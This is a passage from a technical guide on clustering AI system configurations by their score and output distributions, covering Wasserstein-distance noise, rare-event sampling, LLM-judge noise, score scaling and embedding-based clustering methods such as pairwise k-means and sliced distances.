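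Halving the noise floor takes four times as many runs for Uniform and sixteen times as many for Split. Bobkov and Ledoux prove that Split's slower rate applies to every distribution on a bounded scale with a gap in its range of scores. In their proof, the number of runs below the gap varies by chance, so one sample usually has a few more low runs than the other, and matching the two samples means moving the surplus across the whole gap. As a share of all runs, the surplus shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the gap stays the same width, so squared W2 shrinks no faster than that share. Without a gap, a chance surplus of low runs shifts the score at each rank only slightly. Those shifts also shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and squaring them gives the faster rate of $1/n$.

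The split behaviour that an evaluator most wants to find is the hardest to measure, because no distribution on a scale from 0 to 1 has a higher noise floor than Split. On that scale, squared W2 is never larger than W1, which is the area between the two samples' cumulative curves. The expected gap between the curves at any score is greatest when half the runs fall below that score, and for Split this is true at every score between 0 and 1.

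The noise can put configurations in the wrong group. Suppose one group's centre is exactly Split, another's is exactly Uniform, and a new Split configuration has 20 runs. If 8 or fewer of its runs score 0, or 12 or more do, its sample is closer to Uniform than to Split. The configuration is therefore misplaced half the time with 20 runs, and about 6% of the time with 100.

W1 avoids this error, because a sample from Split is never closer in W1 to Uniform than to Split, whatever its share of zeros. Bobkov and Ledoux also show that on a bounded scale the noise in W1 shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, with or without a gap. W2 gives more weight to rare failures, which was the earlier argument for using it, but an evaluator who is looking for split behaviour and has few runs should prefer W1, or at least check that both distances give the same groups.

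Noise also blurs the barycenter. If a group consists of many Split configurations with 20 runs each, its barycenter averages their scores at each rank. The lowest ranks are nearly always 0 and the highest nearly always 1, but the six middle ranks are 0 in some configurations and 1 in others, so their averages range from 0.13 to 0.87. As a result, 30% of the barycenter lies between the peaks, even though every run scored 0 or 1. Adding configurations does not reduce this blur; only adding runs to each configuration does.

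These rates apply only to single-number scores. For outputs described by many numbers, the error in W1 shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, as *Quantified Cramér-Wold Continuity Theorem for the Kantorovich Transport Distance* (2024) notes.

### Rare events

An evaluator cannot cluster configurations by an event that never occurred in the sample. If an event has probability $q$ in each run, the probability that it never occurs in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$.

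| Event rate | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The last column is close to 3 divided by the event rate. Twenty runs without a failure are therefore weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 14%.

Measuring how often an event happens also takes many more runs than seeing it once. In 300 runs, an event with a rate of 1% occurs three times on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and one with a rate of 2% occurs six times, with a standard deviation of 2.4. An evaluator would need about 2,300 runs of each configuration to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between those two rates.

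Clustering can turn chance differences between samples into false groups. If forty identical configurations each score 1 in 99% of runs and 0 in the rest, and each is run 20 times, then on average about 33 will show no failures and about seven will show at least one. The W2 distance between a configuration with one failure and a configuration with none is 0.22, while the distance between any two with none is zero. K-means with two groups would separate the seven from the 33 almost perfectly, and the silhouette score would be high. Because the configurations are identical, repeating the test would put a different set of them in the smaller group.

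Pooling the runs of all forty configurations gives 800 runs, which almost certainly contain a few failures. Pooling is a good way to detect that a failure exists, but it does not show which configurations are prone to it.

### Which runs to include

The calculations above assume that the runs are independent. Runs that share a cache, a memory file or a damaged test environment are not, because one fault can affect several of them. If 20 runs of Split come in five batches of four, and the runs in a batch always succeed or fail together, the noise floor is that of five runs. W2 between two samples is then typically 0.50 instead of 0.35. Starting every run in a fresh environment prevents most of this dependence.

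Settings also have to stay fixed, including the exact version of the model. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows how much small changes can matter. The study used 252 configurations of language models to imitate 85 people who had filled in two psychological questionnaires. In the human data, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. One configuration using GPT-3.5 gave a correlation of 0.24 at a temperature of 1, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Part of this difference may be chance, because a correlation estimated from 85 people is imprecise, but an evaluator who mixed the three temperatures would be pooling three different configurations.

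The number of runs should be similar for all configurations, because small samples can look unusual by chance. A five-run sample from Uniform is typically 0.18 from the true distribution, while a 100-run sample is typically 0.04 from it. If an evaluator looks for rare failures by sorting a group's members from farthest to nearest the barycenter, the configurations with the fewest runs will tend to come first. To check for this, the evaluator can draw the same number of runs at random from each configuration and repeat the clustering.

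Some runs end without a usable score, and how the evaluator handles them can change a distribution more than any real difference in behaviour. Consider a configuration that scores 0.8 whenever it finishes but runs out of time in 20% of runs. Its score is always 0.8 if the evaluator drops the unfinished runs, but if they are scored 0, the configuration looks like a more severe version of Rare failure. The W2 distance between the two resulting distributions is 0.36.

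A time or token budget is part of the configuration, so a run that exceeds it has failed and should usually score 0. Cummins warns that refusals and malformed answers are also part of a configuration's performance, so results based only on usable answers can overstate that performance. Cummins included a simulated person only if the model gave a valid answer to every question, and left out any configuration that completed fewer than half of its 85 people. This removed about 1% of the simulated people and one configuration from the comparison of distributions.

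Truncated answers can affect a comparison without anyone noticing. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judges scored two small models that give feedback to dental hygiene students. One model led the other in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but partly because some of the other model's answers were truncated. The researchers found this only because they checked for missing, off-scale and truncated outputs before comparing scores.

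A run that fails because a server crashed gives no information about the system being evaluated. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each task under identical settings. They excluded infrastructure failures, which they identified from how the run ended, the text of its log and its usage counts. Typical signs were exhausted credit, a dead test environment or no tool use. In the remaining runs, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, had scores in more than one band.

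The last of these signs is ambiguous, because an agent that gives up immediately also uses no tools. A rule based on that sign alone would delete runs that show the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. It is safest to write down the rule before the test, replace each infrastructure failure with a new run, and report how many runs each configuration lost. If one configuration loses runs much more often than the others, it may be causing the failures.

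### Similar prompts

When a distribution covers many tasks, the tasks are a sample, and near-duplicates among them add little information. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for such duplicates in 15 sets of benchmark prompts. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 when the points form tight groups. Every set scored above 0.6, and a set of world history questions scored highest, at 0.90.

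Their correction groups similar prompts and estimates the number of groups from the results. It assumes that all prompts in a group have the same chance of success, and it gives each group equal weight in the average. They tested it on two small language models with four sets of security attacks, running each combination 25 times. Its error in predicting held-out results was 4% to 73% lower than that of methods that treated every prompt as independent.

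The correction can change which model looks better. On one set of attacks, the uncorrected success rates were 0.31 against one model and 0.21 against the other. After the correction, they were 0.26 and 0.24. When people labelled the groups by hand, the rates were 0.20 and 0.23, which reversed the order.

Llewellyn and colleagues estimate that the usual approach overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, 100 prompts would count as 18 independent ones, and the noise floor for Uniform would rise from 0.06 to 0.13. This estimate is probably too pessimistic as a general rule, because it counts each group of related prompts as one, as if a second question on the same subject added no information. Equal weights are also a choice about what to measure. A benchmark may include twenty versions of one attack because that attack is common in practice.

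Near-duplicate tasks are a particular problem for clustering by shape because they can create a peak. If thirty of a hundred tasks are versions of one puzzle that a model cannot solve, the model's score distribution has a large peak at 0 that reflects a single weakness. An evaluator can check for this by keeping one task from each group of similar tasks and replotting the distribution. Repeated runs of a single task do not have this problem.

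Repeating the same tasks more times cannot make up for having too few different tasks. Sediqin and colleagues divide the variance of agents' scores the way Miller does. If most of that variance lies between tasks, an evaluator with money for more runs should spend it on new tasks.

### Testing the distances and the groups

The formulas for the noise floor apply only to known distributions, but an evaluator can measure the floor for real scores by splitting the data. Cummins did this for the questionnaires by dividing the 85 people at random into two halves, calculating the Wasserstein distance between the halves, and repeating this 2,000 times. Cummins could then compare the distances between people and models with the distances between the halves.

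| Questionnaire | Distance between halves of the human data | Range for 95% of splits | Average distance from models to people | Range for the middle 95% of configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.19 | 0.04–0.36 |
| Gut feelings about two ethnic groups | 0.03 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.12 |

On both questionnaires, the average configuration was well outside the human range, but the closest configurations were inside it. The split-half figures are needed to tell whether a distance of 0.07 is large or small.

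Splitting the sample overstates the noise floor, because each half contained only 42 or 43 people, while the comparisons with models used up to 85. Halving the sample multiplies the noise in W1 by about 1.4. To estimate the floor for 50 runs, an evaluator can collect 100 runs from each of a few configurations and split each set in half.

A full check might go as follows:

1. Put all the scores on a common scale and apply the rule for unfinished runs.
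2. Split each configuration's runs into random halves about 2,000 times, and record the middle distance and the range containing 95% of the distances.
3. Compare these with the distances between configurations. If nearly all the configurations are within each other's noise, collect more runs before clustering.
4. Cluster the configurations, using several sets of starting centres.
5. Draw a new sample of the same size from each configuration's own runs, allowing the same run to occur more than once. Cluster these new samples in the same way.
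6. Repeat step 5 several hundred times, and record how often each pair of configurations ends up in the same group.

Steps 5 and 6 are a bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would change if someone repeated the data collection. Pairs of configurations that share a group in nearly every repetition are stable. If a configuration moves between groups, the evaluator should report it as uncertain or give it more runs. In the example of forty identical configurations, each configuration with a single failure would have no failures in 36% of the new samples and would join the other group, so the bootstrap would show that the groups were unreliable.

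When each distribution covers many tasks, the evaluator should draw tasks first and then runs within each task, keeping near-duplicate tasks together as a unit. If all the configurations attempted the same tasks, each repetition should use the same draw of tasks for every configuration. Otherwise a repetition might omit a hard task for one configuration but include it for another, which would add differences that the real data do not contain. DeShong and colleagues paired their samples this way when they compared judges, using 10,000 repetitions.

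The bootstrap only resamples runs the evaluator already has, so it cannot produce a failure that never occurred in them. A configuration with a 5% failure rate shows no failures in 36% of 20-run samples, and in those cases its membership in the group of reliable configurations will look perfectly stable.

Stable groups may also be artificial. In the earlier example, a hundred configurations each have their own constant score, and there are no real groups. Every new sample of runs is identical to the old one, so k-means can return the same arbitrary division every time. Resampling the configurations as well as the runs would reveal part of the problem, because the boundary would then move.

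### The score scale

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) explains that the Wasserstein distance depends on how distance is measured in the space where the distributions lie. Rescaling the scores can therefore change the distances between distributions and the resulting groups, even if every score stays in the same order.

Squaring the scores, for example, keeps 0 and 1 fixed and never changes which of two runs is better. Each of the three configurations in the table gets the same score in every run.

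| Scale | A | B | C | Distance from A to B | Distance from B to C | Best two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | A alone; B with C |
| Squared scores | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.39 | A with B; C alone |

The change does not affect rank correlation, which measures only whether two lists are in the same order, but it moves B from one group to the other in a clustering based on W2.

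Squaring the scores also affects comparisons of spread. A configuration that scores 0.2 in half its runs and 0.8 in the rest has the same mean as Steady, 0.5. After squaring, its mean is 0.34 and Steady's is 0.25. So subtracting the means before clustering does not remove the effect of an arbitrary scale, because the scale also determines which configurations have equal means.

Some scores have a natural unit, such as the fraction of test cases a program passes or the money lost in a simulated business, so equal steps on the scale have a clear meaning. A judge's marks from 1 to 5 have no such unit. The step from 4 to 5 may separate a good answer from a slightly better one, while the step from 1 to 2 may separate a dangerous answer from a useless one.

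An evaluator can handle the dependence on the score scale by clustering on the original scale and on one or two plausible alternatives, then trusting only the groups that appear every time. Replacing each score with its rank among all the runs removes the dependence but also discards the size of the gaps, so a disastrous run counts as only slightly worse than the next worst.

Measures with different ranges need a common scale before anyone can compare distances. Cummins rescaled each questionnaire by its lowest and highest possible totals, which were 6 and 36 for one and −9 and 9 for the other. Using the possible limits is important because if the evaluator rescaled each configuration by its own lowest and highest scores, one that varied between 0.49 and 0.51 would look just like Split.

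### Differences between judges

Judges use the same scale differently, even with the same instructions. In Jukiewicz's study, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini graded the same answers, but the W2 distance between their grade distributions is about 0.29, the same as the distance between Split and Uniform.

Judges also differ in severity. One of the five judges that DeShong and colleagues used reported false statements in the models' answers that the other four did not find. Rank correlation cannot detect a difference in severity, because a judge that always gives one mark less than another puts the answers in the same order. DeShong and colleagues therefore also calculated W1 between the judges' scores, and the share of answers on which two judges were within one mark of each other.

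The scoring scale also affects the results. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) had judges score on scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, and compared how well the scores matched human ratings in 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Each scale was the best in at least one combination, so no scale is safe to adopt without testing.

A judge's score for a single answer can also be uncertain. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using the probabilities that a judge assigned to each mark from 1 to 9. With the marks rescaled to 0–1, GPT-4o's average standard deviation was 0.10 on one benchmark and 0.12 on another. The answer was fixed, so all of this spread came from the judge.

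This is as large as the spread of the Rare failure profile, whose standard deviation is 0.115. A system that gave exactly the same answer in every run could therefore appear to vary as much as one that fails outright in 5% of runs. If the judge's errors do not depend on the quality of the answer, the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{observed score})=\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{judge})$$

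A judge that wavers between two marks can even create two peaks.

Asking the judge to reason before giving a mark reduced GPT-4o's standard deviation to 0.04 on both benchmarks. That figure may understate the judge's uncertainty, because Wang, Zhang and Choi used a single reasoning text for each answer, always choosing the most likely next word, and measured only the uncertainty that remained after it. The marks might have varied more if the judge had written a different text each time. The reduced spread also did not make the judges more accurate. When the score was the probability-weighted average mark, judging without reasoning gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons.

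### Reducing judge error

If the same judge scores every configuration, a constant error, such as always scoring 0.1 too low, doesn't change the distances between configurations, except where scores hit the end of the scale. But using a single judge does not correct uneven steps between marks, and the judge may favour some configurations over others. DeShong and colleagues tested for such favouritism by comparing each judge's preference for its own model family with an outside judge's preference for that family, and no judge met their criterion for bias.

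Judging the same output several times separates the judge's noise from the system's variation. With two independent judgments of each output, half the average squared difference between them estimates the judge's variance. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the judge's noise has one of 0.10, the quality of the outputs has a standard deviation of about 0.11.

That subtraction corrects the spread but leaves the shape of the histogram blurred. The evaluator can sharpen the shape by averaging several judgments of each output before building the histogram. Averaging four judgments reduces the judge's standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05, but no amount of averaging corrects a mistake that the judge makes every time.

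When the judge does not reason first and the software reveals the probability of each mark, the evaluator can get the benefit of repeated judging from a single call. The average of the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, equals the value that the average of repeated judgments would converge to. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that in 92 of 120 comparisons, this weighted average agreed with human preferences better than the most likely mark did.

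An anchored rubric describes what earns each mark, often with an example answer. It should make different judges' marks agree more closely, although the evidence is indirect. DeShong and colleagues gave their judges rubrics with only a few levels, expecting this to improve agreement with experts, but they have not yet tested this. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, argue for finer scales because answers of different quality get the same mark on a five-point scale. They measured how often a judge's separate marks for two answers conflicted with its choice in a direct comparison. For one large model, the conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9% when they combined a finer scale with a probability-weighted average.

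The finer scale also helps clustering, because the gaps between scores on a five-point scale make the noise floor fall more slowly as the number of runs grows. The harm is limited, since moving a score across a gap of 0.25 adds only a sixteenth as much to squared W2 as moving it across the full scale. But a scale with many marks is harder to anchor, because nobody can write a useful description for each of a hundred marks. A reasonable compromise is to describe a few marks and let the judge use the values between them.

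Checking whether the judge is right requires comparing its marks with people's. DeShong and colleagues warn that judges that share a bias can agree with one another and still be wrong. They propose that experts grade a set of answers without seeing the judges' marks. A judge would pass if it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. They have not done this, so their study shows only how similar the judges are.

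When scores will be clustered, a human check of the judge should include answers from every group and from each peak in the group's score distribution, since a judge may be accurate on average but unreliable on one kind of output. Suppose a group has a second peak at 0.3, and people rate the answers in that peak as highly as the rest. The peak then comes from the judge's scoring rather than from worse answers. A few dozen well-chosen answers could be enough to detect this error.

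### Frequencies and probabilities

The method needs sampled frequencies, meaning how often each score occurs when the evaluator repeats the whole run. Language models also produce two other kinds of probability, which can seem like substitutes that take less computation.

A token probability is the chance that the model assigns to a particular next piece of text, such as the mark "4". If a judge gives its mark immediately, these probabilities match the frequencies that repeated sampling at the same settings would produce, provided the evaluator removes invalid replies and rescales the rest. They also contain no sampling noise. For the uniform distribution, the expected squared distance between two samples of size $n$ is $1/(3(n+1))$. Comparing one sample with the known distribution instead roughly halves this, to $1/(6n)$.

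The token probabilities no longer match the spread of marks over repeated runs when the model writes anything before the mark. For example, a judge's reasoning may find a serious error in half of its runs and no error in the rest, and in each case the judge is then almost certain of its mark. The token probabilities from any one run have a single narrow peak, although the marks from repeated runs have two. The problem is larger for an agent that takes a hundred steps, because its final score depends on choices it makes along the way.

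Software can also alter the probabilities before the evaluator sees them. The formula printed in *TrustJudge* applies an exponential to each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a judge put all its probability on one of a hundred possible marks, the formula would leave that mark with less than 3%. The resulting average may still be useful for ranking answers, but the spread of the rescaled probabilities no longer describes the judge's uncertainty.

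A stated probability is a number the model writes when asked how likely it is to succeed. It can change from one run to the next and need not match the token probabilities or the frequencies. To test it, the evaluator can take all the tasks to which the model gave about an 80% chance and check whether it passed about 80% of them. This check requires repeated runs or many tasks, so stated probabilities do not remove the need for sampling.

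## Clustering text and other outputs with many dimensions

Two configurations can earn the same scores for very different answers, so an evaluator may want to cluster the answers themselves. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If a configuration answers one prompt 50 times, its answers become 50 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The Wasserstein distance between two configurations still measures how far, at minimum, one set of points must move to match the other. But points in many dimensions have no natural order, so sorting no longer finds the plan that moves them least.

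### Which differences count

The ground distance between two answers is usually the straight-line distance between their embeddings, so the choice of embedding model determines which differences count. An embedding model may place "I deleted the backup" and "I did not delete the backup" close together because they have the same topic and nearly the same words, although a safety evaluator would want them far apart.

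Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who use language models and found that they often talked about the "distribution" of a model's outputs but had no shared definition of it for text. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido, and she wondered whether that made the stories similar. The interviewees mostly judged such questions by reading outputs, and they needed to read anywhere from a handful to hundreds. They cared about the typical output, the spread, the points where outputs diverge and the rare outliers, all of which have statistical counterparts. But they wanted to decide for themselves which features of the text should vary.

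An evaluator therefore has to decide which differences matter before choosing an embedding model. To test a model, the evaluator can write a few dozen pairs of answers, some that differ only in wording and some that differ in a way that matters, and see whether the model places the answers in the second kind of pair farther apart.

Broad patterns can stay the same when the embedding model changes. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared 32 models by their answers to 10,000 prompts, then repeated the comparison with three other embedding models, one of them 73 times smaller than the original. The ranking of model pairs by distance hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. This is reassuring for comparisons over thousands of varied prompts, but it is little evidence that an embedding captures one specific difference,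 such as whether an agent admits a mistake.

### Sampling error

Estimating a distance accurately takes far more runs when the outputs have many dimensions. Xu and Yao derive an error bound for their relative depth measure, and part of that error comes from sampling each distribution. In their bound, halving this part takes four times as many points in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in ten. Adding more configurations reduces a separate part of the error, but not this one.

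As an extreme example, suppose two configurations behave identically, and their embeddings have 1,000 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Any two answers are then about 45 apart. With 100 answers from each configuration, even the best matching leaves paired answers about 43 apart, so the measured W2 distance is about 43, although the true distance is zero.

When every possible match costs nearly the same, the transport plan hardly matters. The squared distance is then close to the average squared distance between randomly paired answers:

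$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2=\|m_X-m_Y\|^2+V_X+V_Y$$

Here $m_X$ and $m_Y$ are the average embeddings of the two configurations, and $V_X$ and $V_Y$ are their total variances. The evaluator would be clustering on averages and overall spread, which takes much less computation to do directly.

Real embeddings are less extreme, because their coordinates are correlated and most of the variation lies in fewer directions. Compressing the embeddings to a few dimensions also reduces the noise, but may discard the difference the evaluator is looking for. With or without compression, the evaluator can measure the noise floor by splitting each configuration's answers in half, as with scores.

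### A barycenter far from its own group

More data would not fix another problem, which comes from the geometry of the distributions. In ordinary flat space, the squared distance from a point $C$ to the midpoint $M$ of $A$ and $B$ is

$$d^2(C,M)=\tfrac12 d^2(C,A)+\tfrac12 d^2(C,B)-\tfrac14 d^2(A,B)$$

The midpoint is therefore at least as close to $C$ as the farther of $A$ and $B$ is. For single-number scores, the same formula holds for the Wasserstein distance. For outputs with two or more dimensions, the space of distributions is curved, and the formula gives only a lower limit on the distance to the midpoint. Zhuang and colleagues used this to construct a case in which k-means with barycenters puts a distribution in the wrong group.

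The numbers below meet the conditions of their example. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for how detailed an answer is and one for how formal it is. Each configuration gives two kinds of answer equally often.

| Configuration | Half of its answers (detail, formality) | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| B | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| C | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| D | (6.7, 1) | (6.7, −1) |

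One group contains many copies of A and B and a single copy of C, and the other contains only copies of D. The optimal plan for turning A into C moves A's formal answers to C's formal answers and A's informal answers to C's informal ones. Only the detail changes, by 1 for half the answers and by 5 for the rest, so the squared distance is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. The squared distance from B to C is also 13. The squared distance from C to D is 3.7² = 13.69, so C is closer to every member of its own group than to any member of the other.

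But C is nearer the wrong group's barycenter. The shortest way to turn A into B keeps each answer's level of detail and reverses its formality, so their barycenter has answers at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). All its answers have neutral formality, although A, B and C each give formal answers half the time and informal answers the other half. Matching this barycenter to C means changing every answer's formality by 1 as well as its detail, which raises the squared distance to 14. In flat space it would have been 12. The other group's barycenter is D itself, at a squared distance of 13.69 from C, so k-means assigns C to D's group. The single copy of C moves its own group's barycenter slightly towards it, but not enough to change the result if there are enough copies of A and B.

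Barycenters can also change abruptly. If the formality values in A and B were ±2.1 instead of ±1, the shortest way to turn A into B would be to keep each answer's formality and reverse its level of detail. Their barycenter would then have one formal and one informal kind of answer, both with a middling level of detail. The switch happens as soon as the formality values pass ±2, so a small change in how an embedding model scales its coordinates could replace a group centre with a completely different one.

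### Using pairwise distances instead

The simplest fix is to drop the barycenter. Zhuang and colleagues assign each distribution to the group whose current members have the smallest average squared distance from it, and repeat until the groups stop changing. In the example, C's average squared distance is 13 to the copies of A and B, and 13.69 to the copies of D, so C stays in the right group.

This method can still get stuck in a poor grouping if it starts from a bad guess. The other method, a semidefinite relaxation, needs no starting guess. It represents a grouping as a table with one number for each pair of distributions. The number is 0 if the two are in different groups and otherwise 1 divided by the size of their group. Multiplying each pair's squared distance by its number and adding the results gives a total, which is smallest for the best grouping. Searching all such tables would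 take too long, so the relaxation also allows intermediate values that satisfy a few mathematical constraints. The resulting problem has no false minima where an algorithm could get stuck.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the three methods on a slightly blurred version of their example, with 50 repetitions at each size. The table shows how often each method recovered the groups exactly.

| Number of distributions | K-means with barycenters | K-means with pairwise distances | Semidefinite relaxation |
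|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 40% | 82% | 100% |
| 202 | 34% | 84% | 100% |
| 303 | 46% | 72% | 100% |

Whenever the barycenter method failed, it had misplaced a distribution corresponding to C. These rates come from an example designed to make barycenters fail, so they don't show how often the problem arises in practice. Tests on images are better evidence of that. Zhuang and colleagues treated each image as a distribution of brightness over the plane and measured the share of images that each method put in the wrong group.

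| Images | Ordinary k-means on pixels | K-means with barycenters | K-means with pairwise distances | Semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 zeros and 100 fives (MNIST) | 0.295 | 0.310 | 0.156 | 0.235 |
| 400 zeros and 200 fives (MNIST) | 0.362 | 0.324 | 0.185 | 0.279 |
| T-shirts, trousers and dresses | 0.138 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.082 |
| Postal digits 0, 5 and 7 | 0.284 | 0.240 | 0.159 | 0.206 |

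MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the first row, putting every image in one group would give an error of 0.333, so the barycenter method was barely useful. It tended to split the zeros by how slanted or stretched they were, and mixed some with the fives. Pairwise distances gave the lowest error on all four datasets. The relaxation had the second-lowest error each time, despite its perfect record in the simulation.

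The evidence is limited. All four image tests used groups of unequal size, none of the tests used text, and Zhuang and colleagues say that more work is needed to establish when their methods are preferable. In another simulation, with four equal groups of ten-dimensional normal distributions, k-means with pairwise distances did no better than k-means with barycenters, and both misplaced about 10% of the distributions. Even so, an evaluator with a few dozen configurations has little reason to risk the barycenter method, because pairwise distances are feasible to compute at that scale.

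### The cost of pairwise distances

Forty configurations form only 780 pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of configurations. For the 300 MNIST images, the pairwise method took about 525 seconds, compared with 389 for the barycenter method and 0.01 for ordinary k-means. Doubling the number of images quadrupled the pairwise time.

Each exact distance is also slow to compute in many dimensions. *Spectral Clustering for Discrete Distributions* (Wang, Qiao and Fan, 2024) describes an entropic approximation, often called the Sinkhorn method, which takes time proportional to $m^2$ per round, where $m$ is the number of points in each set. It adds a penalty to the transport cost that favours plans that spread each point's probability over many destinations. A small penalty gives nearly the exact distance but needs more rounds. A large penalty spreads the probability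 so widely that the result behaves like maximum mean discrepancy, which depends much less on how the points are matched. Zhuang and colleagues used the entropic approximation for their image tests.

Linear optimal transport reduces the number of transport problems instead. The evaluator picks one reference distribution, finds the best transport plan from it to each configuration, and records where each reference point goes. The straight-line distance between two such records approximates the W2 distance between the configurations. For 300 configurations, the evaluator solves 300 transport problems instead of 44,850. Quantile functions are used in the same way for single scores, except that the distances between them are exact.

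Wang and colleagues use pairwise distances for spectral clustering, which can find groups that have no meaningful centre. They convert each distance $D$ into a similarity $\exp(-\gamma D^2)$, where $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and link each distribution only to its most similar neighbours. The algorithm then looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. This would suit configurations that change gradually, such as one model at twenty temperatures, because a chain of close neighbours connects the two ends of the series even if they are far apart. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, spectral clustering was more accurate than methods based on barycenters. The evaluator has to choose $\gamma$ and the number of neighbours as well as the number of groups.

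### Slicing

With sliced Wasserstein distance, the evaluator can again use sorting. The evaluator picks a random direction in the embedding space and records how far along it each answer lies, which gives one number per answer. Sorting these numbers gives the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance in that direction, and the sliced distance averages these distances over many directions.

*Automated regime classification in multidimensional time series data using sliced Wasserstein k-means* (Luan and Hamp, 2025) presents a k-means algorithm based on this idea for grouping periods of financial data. The algorithm uses the same directions throughout, so it projects and sorts each distribution only once. Each group's centre is a set of one-dimensional barycenters, one for each direction, which avoids computing a barycenter in the full space. There may be no distribution that matches all these one-dimensional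 barycenters at once, so the centre is useful for assigning members but hard to interpret. Luan and Hamp ran the algorithm from many random starts and used the distance between the final centres to select good results. They tested it on simulated data and currency exchange rates, not on text.

Slicing can dilute a difference that lies in only one direction. If two sets of answers in $d$ dimensions are identical except for a shift of length $\delta$, the average squared distance over all directions is $\delta^2/d$. Multiplying by $d$ restores the size of the shift but also magnifies the noise. If refusals differ from other answers along one direction out of thousands, most slices will show mainly unrelated variation. An evaluator who knows of such a direction should measure it separately.

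Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, extended slicing to compare large collections of text. They represent each text by a cloud of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), instead of a single embedding. Averaging the vectors would lose information, because two clouds can have the same average but different spreads. SOL works as follows:

1. Project every text's cloud onto a random direction and sort the results, which gives each text a quantile function.
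2. Multiply that function by a random function and take the area under the product, which reduces each text to one number.
3. Sort the numbers from each collection and compute the W2 distance between them.
4. Repeat with many random directions and functions, and average the squared distances.

The bound on SOL's sampling error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of texts, regardless of the dimension of the vectors. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many texts, which is slow but still far better than the rate for the full Wasserstein distance in hundreds of dimensions. With 5,000 texts in each collection, SOL took about one second to compute, after GPT-2 Large took 71 seconds to embed the texts.

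SOL detected a failure that two common measures missed. Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced 3,000 web texts with copies of a single text, and SOL rose sharply. Token entropy, which measures the variety of words within each text, hardly changed. Generative perplexity, which measures how unlikely the texts are under a reference model, improved from 14.1 to 8.9. Both average a property of individual texts, so they don't detect repetition across texts.

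The choice of embedding model mattered here too. Kornhardt and colleagues ranked eight text generators by SOL and compared the result with human judgments of how human-like the texts were. The lowest rank correlation was 0.88 with embeddings from GPT-2 Large and 0.95 with embeddings from the larger model Dream. They recommend 5,000 texts per collection, far more than an evaluator normally collects from one configuration on one prompt. They used SOL to measure how well generators imitate real text, not to cluster configurations.

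Another way to reduce the data to one dimension is to study only the distances between answers. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) embeds repeated answers to one prompt and uses the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance to compare distributions of these distances. This can show that one set of answers is more scattered than another. But a configuration that always gives the same wrong answer would look identical to one that always gives the same right answer, because the distances are all zero in both cases.

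### Maps of language models

The closest existing work to clustering AI systems by their outputs compares whole models over many prompts. Qiao and colleagues gave 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families, including GPT and Claude, and collected one answer per prompt from each model. Their main measure is the distance between two models' answers to the same prompt, averaged over all prompts.

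They also used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the internal arrangement of two sets of points. For each model, they calculated how dissimilar its answers to different prompts were from one another. If $C[a,b]$ is the dissimilarity between one model's answers $a$ and $b$, and $C'[c,d]$ is the same for the other model's answers $c$ and $d$, the measure is

$$\min_\pi\sum_{a,b,c,d}\left(C[a,b]-C'[c,d]\right)^2\pi_{ac}\,\pi_{bd}$$

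where $\pi_{ac}$ is the amount of probability matched between $a$ and $c$. Suppose each of two models gives four answers that form two tight pairs, with the same gap between the pairs. The measure is zero even if the models are writing about entirely different things. The calculation is so demanding that Qiao and colleagues used only 256 of the prompts.

Twenty-one of the 32 models had a nearest neighbour from their own family by average distance, and 14 did by the Gromov–Wasserstein measure. About five would if neighbours were random. Models from the same family therefore resemble one another more in what they write than in how their answers are arranged.

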